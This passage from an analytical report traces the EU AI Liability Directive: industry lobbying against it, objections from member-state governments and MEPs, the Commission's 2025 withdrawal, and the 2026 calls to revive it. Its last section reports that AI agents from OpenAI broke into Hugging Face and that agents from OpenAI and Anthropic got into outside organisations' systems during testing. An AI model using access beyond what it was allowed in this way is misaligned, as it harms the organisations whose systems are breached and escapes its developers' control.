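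Wagner's remaining cases include some that consumer groups cared about most, though they may look minor to a specialist in product liability. BEUC's *Proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2023) gives the example of an insurer whose AI system refuses a policy because of biased or incorrect data. For that customer, the new Product Liability Directive is no substitute for the AI Liability Directive. DIGITALEUROPE's argument is therefore strong for physical accidents caused by defective products, but weak for discrimination and for mistakes by companies that merely use AI.

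### Parliament's studies: more liability, but not this directive

Hacker also wrote the European Parliament's first study of the proposal, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, published on 19 September 2024. Hacker (2024) faulted the Commission for examining too few alternatives and for cutting short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, one neglected option was to combine strict liability with a cap on what companies would have to pay. Because Hacker wrote the study himself, it is not independent support for his earlier criticism.

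Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* reports that Hacker concluded the directive was still needed, but with a different scope. He wanted it to cover general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and to combine fault-based and strict liability. He also recommended turning it into a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state. This recommendation partly matches DIGITALEUROPE's 2020 objection that "AI" is a poor starting point for a law. But DIGITALEUROPE used that objection to argue against special rules, whereas Hacker wanted to extend them to other software.

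In a July 2025 study, Bertolini opposed withdrawing the proposal. Bertolini expected that without common rules, governments would write their own, as Germany had already done for automated driving, and companies would face a different law in each country. But Bertolini considered adopting the directive unchanged "even more problematic", because courts would struggle to fit it into 27 national systems, claimants would gain little, and it could obstruct a better law later.

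Bertolini's preferred alternative was strict liability for high-risk AI. A single operator, whoever controls the system and profits from its use, would be answerable to the injured person. The operator could insure itself, raise its prices and recover money from other companies that contributed to the accident. Bertolini's second choice was an EU rule on fault for high-risk systems.

Wagner had called strict liability for operators "the worst of all possible outcomes". He wanted liability to fall on the manufacturer, which can make the system safer, rather than on an operator that can hardly influence it. Bertolini, however, saw no evidence that product liability makes manufacturers invest more in safety, and thought the law should mainly get victims compensated quickly and cheaply. Under his approach, the baby's parents could sue the cleaning company, which would then have to argue with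 the robot's manufacturer about whose mistake it was.

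## The industry campaign and the Commission's withdrawal

Several other business associations lobbied on AI liability, and they disagreed about whether to improve the directive or get rid of it. Nine associations sent the first joint letter to Commissioners Thierry Breton and Didier Reynders on 24 August 2022, five weeks before the Commission published its proposal. The signatories listed in ZPP's *The upcoming revision of the EU liability framework* (2022) include the technology associations CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), and ZPP itself, a Polish employers' union, but not DIGITALEUROPE.

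The nine associations asked the Commission to keep an AI liability directive balanced, but did not oppose having one. They asked for the burden of proof to be eased or reversed only in very specific cases, depending on the harm and on how opaque the product was. They knew of no evidence that the existing Product Liability Directive put consumers at a disadvantage. They also wanted to keep standalone software out of that law, arguing that software cannot physically act on a person or object and that bugs are inherent in developing it.

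The Commission's proposals gave industry groups some of what they had asked for. The AI Liability Directive did not fully reverse the burden of proof, but the new Product Liability Directive would cover software.

### Amend it or drop it?

After the text was published, most associations asked for changes. All four compared here wanted to narrow Article 3, the disclosure rule. BusinessEurope, the confederation of national business federations, warned in *Product liability and AI liability directives* (2023) against "fishing expeditions", in which someone demands documents in the hope of finding a reason to sue.

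Eurochambres was most worried about disclosure requests from people who had not yet sued, because most national systems have no stage for such requests before a lawsuit. It wanted to limit them to people with a concrete and identifiable interest and to give companies a set period to respond. It also suggested that courts should order disclosure only from defendants, and said that security and access controls needed the same protection as trade secrets.

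The Irish business group Ibec pointed out that a competitor could pose as a potential claimant to learn how a rival worked. Ibec's *DETE Consultation on the AI Liability Directive* (2023) suggests asking claimants to prove a connection to the developer or its system, such as having bought or used the system. A court that took this example as the test would have turned away the baby's parents and the rejected job applicant, who had done neither. Ibec also wanted courts to order disclosure only if a claim was probable, not merely plausible. That would have stopped more weak claims, but a claimant often needs the company's records to show that her claim is probable.

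Another of Ibec's requests would have disadvantaged claimants less. Ibec wanted the directive to specify that companies had to disclose only the records that the AI Act already required them to keep. This was close to the Commission's stated purpose, and companies would have known in advance what a court could ask for.

MedTech Europe (2022), which represents medical device makers, called the disclosure rule "excessive and one sided". Like Ibec, it wanted claimants to disclose evidence too. DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories later made the same request for the Product Liability Directive.

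MedTech Europe and Ibec both said that Article 4, the presumption of causality, would in effect reverse the burden of proof and force defendants to prove a negative. BusinessEurope described the rules on proof in both liability proposals as "guilty until proven innocent". This was an exaggeration for the AI Liability Directive, because the claimant would first have had to establish the defendant's fault.

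Eurochambres raised a more technical objection about the many countries whose laws distinguish between breaking a rule and being at fault for breaking it. Under Article 3(5), a court would have presumed a breach if the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, and Article 4 would then have treated that breach as fault. In those countries, a company could have lost on both points by failing to produce one document. Eurochambres proposed new wording to prevent this.

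The four differed most on whether the directive should exist. Eurochambres welcomed a separate law on AI liability because, unlike the Product Liability Directive, businesses harmed by AI could use it, but it questioned whether the EU had the power to interfere so much with national court procedure. Ibec welcomed the Commission's rejection of strict liability but wanted to pause the talks until the AI Act was closer to its final form. BusinessEurope also wanted the EU to finish the AI Act first. Only MedTech Europe questioned the need for a separate directive, saying its provisions could have gone into the AI Act or the Product Liability Directive. DIGITALEUROPE's position in September 2022 was closest to MedTech Europe's.

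### January 2025: the call for withdrawal

In November 2024, DIGITALEUROPE asked policymakers to drop the proposal, and other associations soon did the same. On 17 January 2025, eight digital lobby groups complained to the Commission about the burden of the AI Act and said the directive would add a layer of regulation "that may not be necessary", according to Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*.

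Twelve associations went further at the end of the month and called for the directive's withdrawal. Their statement is dated 29 January in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025) and 28 January in *Joint statement* (2025) from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU). The signatories included associations of drug companies, household appliance makers and software firms. DIGITALEUROPE did not sign, and neither did BusinessEurope, Eurochambres or Ibec, the three that had asked for amendments.

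Five of the twelve had signed the August 2022 letter: CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, ITI, ZPP and the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic. They had wanted to keep standalone software out of the Product Liability Directive then, but now argued that the directive's coverage of software and AI made a second law largely unnecessary. DIGITALEUROPE's argument had changed similarly.

The coalition wanted governments to apply the new Product Liability Directive and test it in practice before the EU considered anything else. But the EU would learn little from this about claims the directive doesn't cover, such as those for discrimination.

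Two of the coalition's other arguments were weaker. The coalition cited an appraisal by the European Parliament's research service as confirmation that nobody had shown a clear legal gap. But by the coalition's own account, the appraisal found that the Commission had been unclear about how the directive would interact with other laws, which is a different criticism. The coalition also feared the directive would disrupt contracts that divide liability between businesses, but the directive covered only non-contractual claims, which limited that risk.

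### Doubts in the Council

By then the proposal already faced resistance from national governments, which vote on EU laws in the Council. Talks had paused while the EU negotiated the AI Act. When officials discussed the directive again on 17 May 2024, most governments had serious reservations about continuing, according to France's comments in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Commission nevertheless sent its updated text in July.

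That Council document, dated 17 October 2024, contains written comments from 14 governments. France said that special AI rules on fault did not seem justified and that it still did not want to resume negotiations. The others were less blunt, but few were happy with both articles:

| Government | Disclosure of evidence | Presumption of causality |
|---|---|---|
| France | French law already does most of this | Too imprecise and complex |
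| Finland | Strongly opposed to disclosure before a lawsuit | Very difficult to understand |
| Sweden | Not convinced that new rules are needed | Too complex, could cause legal uncertainty |
| Lithuania | Interferes too much with national procedure | Could stay, with fewer conditions |
| Italy | Hard to reconcile with Italian law, could encourage unfounded claims | Could stay if it does not become strict liability in disguise |
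| Netherlands | Judges need more discretion | Good tool, but the conditions would make proof harder |
| Belgium | Belgian law has no "potential claimant" | Too complicated, helps victims too little |
| Croatia | Asking the defendant first seems reasonable | Accepted |

Some of these objections resemble industry's. Finland, like Eurochambres, disliked disclosure before a lawsuit, and Italy worried about weak claims. Czechia thought it was hard to judge whether the rules were necessary without any experience of such cases.

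Other governments thought the directive did too little for injured people. The Netherlands gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair but the steering failed. The claimant would have to prove that the software was to blame before she could use the presumption. The Dutch government wanted the presumption to cover the whole link between the fault and the damage, and it wanted to delete two of the exceptions. Belgium asked why victims of AI systems that are not high-risk should get less protection. Latvia suggested considering strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits.

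The governments disagreed about what the directive should say, so a compromise would have been hard to find. An amendment to satisfy the Netherlands would probably have made the directive less acceptable to Italy, and Finland could not accept Article 3 without a rewrite. But Poland, which chaired Council meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing, according to the European Parliament's page on the directive.

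### The split in Parliament

Two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) led opposing sides. Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party, was rapporteur for the Legal Affairs committee, so he drafted Parliament's position. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, drafted the opinion of the Internal Market committee. In his January 2025 draft, Złotowski called a directive at this stage "premature and unnecessary".

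The Internal Market committee debated the proposed directive on 28 January, as the twelve associations were publishing their call. Złotowski wanted to see the full effect of the Product Liability Directive first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said many stakeholders had told her the Commission should withdraw the proposal because current law covered every known case, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive. Voss thought it could replace 27 different sets of rules, but was prepared to drop it if it added no value for businesses, consumers or governments.

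Voss then opened a public consultation in February that was to run until 17 March. He asked whether AI posed legal challenges that existing rules did not cover, whether liability rules harmed innovation, and whether the directive should become a regulation, as Kroet reports in *EU lawmaker canvasses business to weigh scope AI liability rules*. The Commission moved to withdraw the directive before the consultation closed.

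### From announcement to formal withdrawal

On 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the directive among the proposals it planned to withdraw, because it foresaw no agreement. It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. According to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, CCIA Europe welcomed the decision but remained concerned about the number of other digital laws on the way. Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave a "Wild West" benefiting only big tech, as quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

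Parliament and the Council had six months to object. On 7 April, civil society groups including BEUC, Mozilla and the free-speech organisation Article 19 asked the Commission for new AI liability rules. They argued that without them, people's chances of compensation would depend on which country they lived in (Kroet, *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say*). That month, Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, asked for an updated directive in the next package to simplify digital law (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*).

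Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, defended the withdrawal before the Legal Affairs committee on 9 April. She said that governments implement directives in different ways and that she preferred regulations. She also wanted to apply the AI Act fully and simplify the existing digital rules before proposing new ones, according to Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. Only the second reason explains why the Commission offered no replacement, because the first was an argument for turning the proposal into a regulation, which Hacker had recommended and Voss was asking about.

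The Internal Market committee adopted Złotowski's opinion by 32 votes to 15 on 20 May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the formal notice on 6 October, as recorded in EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal in the EU's Court of Justice. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone had predicted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that the Court would probably uphold it unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately. On 3 December the Legal Affairs committee voted against suing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

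### Did industry bring the directive down?

Supporters of the directive in Parliament mainly blamed pressure from the technology industry for the withdrawal, according to Bird & Bird. Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office, similarly writes in *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* that companies complained of "more digital red tape" and that the Commission then withdrew the proposal.

The arguments and the timing are consistent with the campaign having influenced the withdrawal. Twelve associations asked for the directive to be withdrawn in the name of simplification and competitiveness, and the Commission announced its withdrawal about two weeks later. Virkkunen wanted to apply the AI Act before adding new rules, which was close to what DIGITALEUROPE had asked for in November. Hahn's remark shows that stakeholders put their case to at least one MEP, and the reason she repeated closely resembled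 DIGITALEUROPE's claim that no examples showed a need for more legislation.

But people can reach the same conclusion separately, and two weeks is a short time for one joint statement to change the Commission's plans for the year. Hahn also did not name the stakeholders. Records of meetings with commissioners or internal papers on the 2025 work programme would be much better evidence of influence than similar wording.

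The Commission attributed the withdrawal to deadlock. Jozef Síkela, the Commissioner for International Partnerships, repeated this explanation in Parliament on 22 October 2026, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward", according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The governments' written comments support this account. They expressed reservations in May 2024, almost six months before DIGITALEUROPE asked policymakers to drop the proposal, and many of these concerned national court procedure rather than costs to industry. Companies may have lobbied governments earlier, but the comments do not show it.

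The Commission's new priorities, rather than the deadlock, explain when it withdrew the proposal. It already knew about the governments' reservations when it updated the proposal in July 2024. Seven months later, the Council had still not taken an official position and Voss had not yet written his draft report. But a new Commission had taken office in December, promising to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive, and an unpopular proposal was easy to give up.

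Frattone also raises the possibility of American influence, because US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised the EU's approach to AI at a summit in Paris. She adds that the directive's prospects were already poor.

Most likely, opposition in the Council made the directive expendable, and the simplification drive determined when the Commission withdrew it. Industry had campaigned for simplification and against this directive, so it probably contributed to the withdrawal. There is no good evidence that the Commission would have kept the proposal without that campaign, and even less that DIGITALEUROPE's part in it was decisive.

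### The calls for revival in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission began looking into the break-in and other reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into outside organisations' systems during testing. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that these incidents renewed the debate over who should pay when an AI system causes harm before it is on sale.

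Several MEPs called for liability rules when Parliament debated AI on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), she wanted a new liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

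The 2022 text would not have suited these incidents well. The directive was open to businesses, so a European company could have used it after an AI agent broke into its systems. But Article 3 applied only to high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose model in a developer's own tests would probably not have counted as one. France had noted in 2024 that the proposal left out the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, on whom the final AI Act had since imposed new duties. The company would also have had to prove fault, for instance that the developer had carelessly failed to contain the agent. Van Sparrentak's broader act would address the problem more directly than reviving the old proposal.

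Opponents of reviving the directive said the EU already had enough rules. At a summit in Dublin that October, Virkkunen repeatedly said the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, also pointed to the Act and accused Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. But parts of the Act were not yet in force, and Kokalari had led Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part of it. Benifei's objection would apply even to a fully enforced Act, because fines can punish a company for breaking the rules but do not compensate the people it harmed.

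MEPs also argued for reviving the proposal in parliamentary question E-10-2026-003743 to the Commission, to which no published answer is known. In the October debate, Síkela said only that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability.
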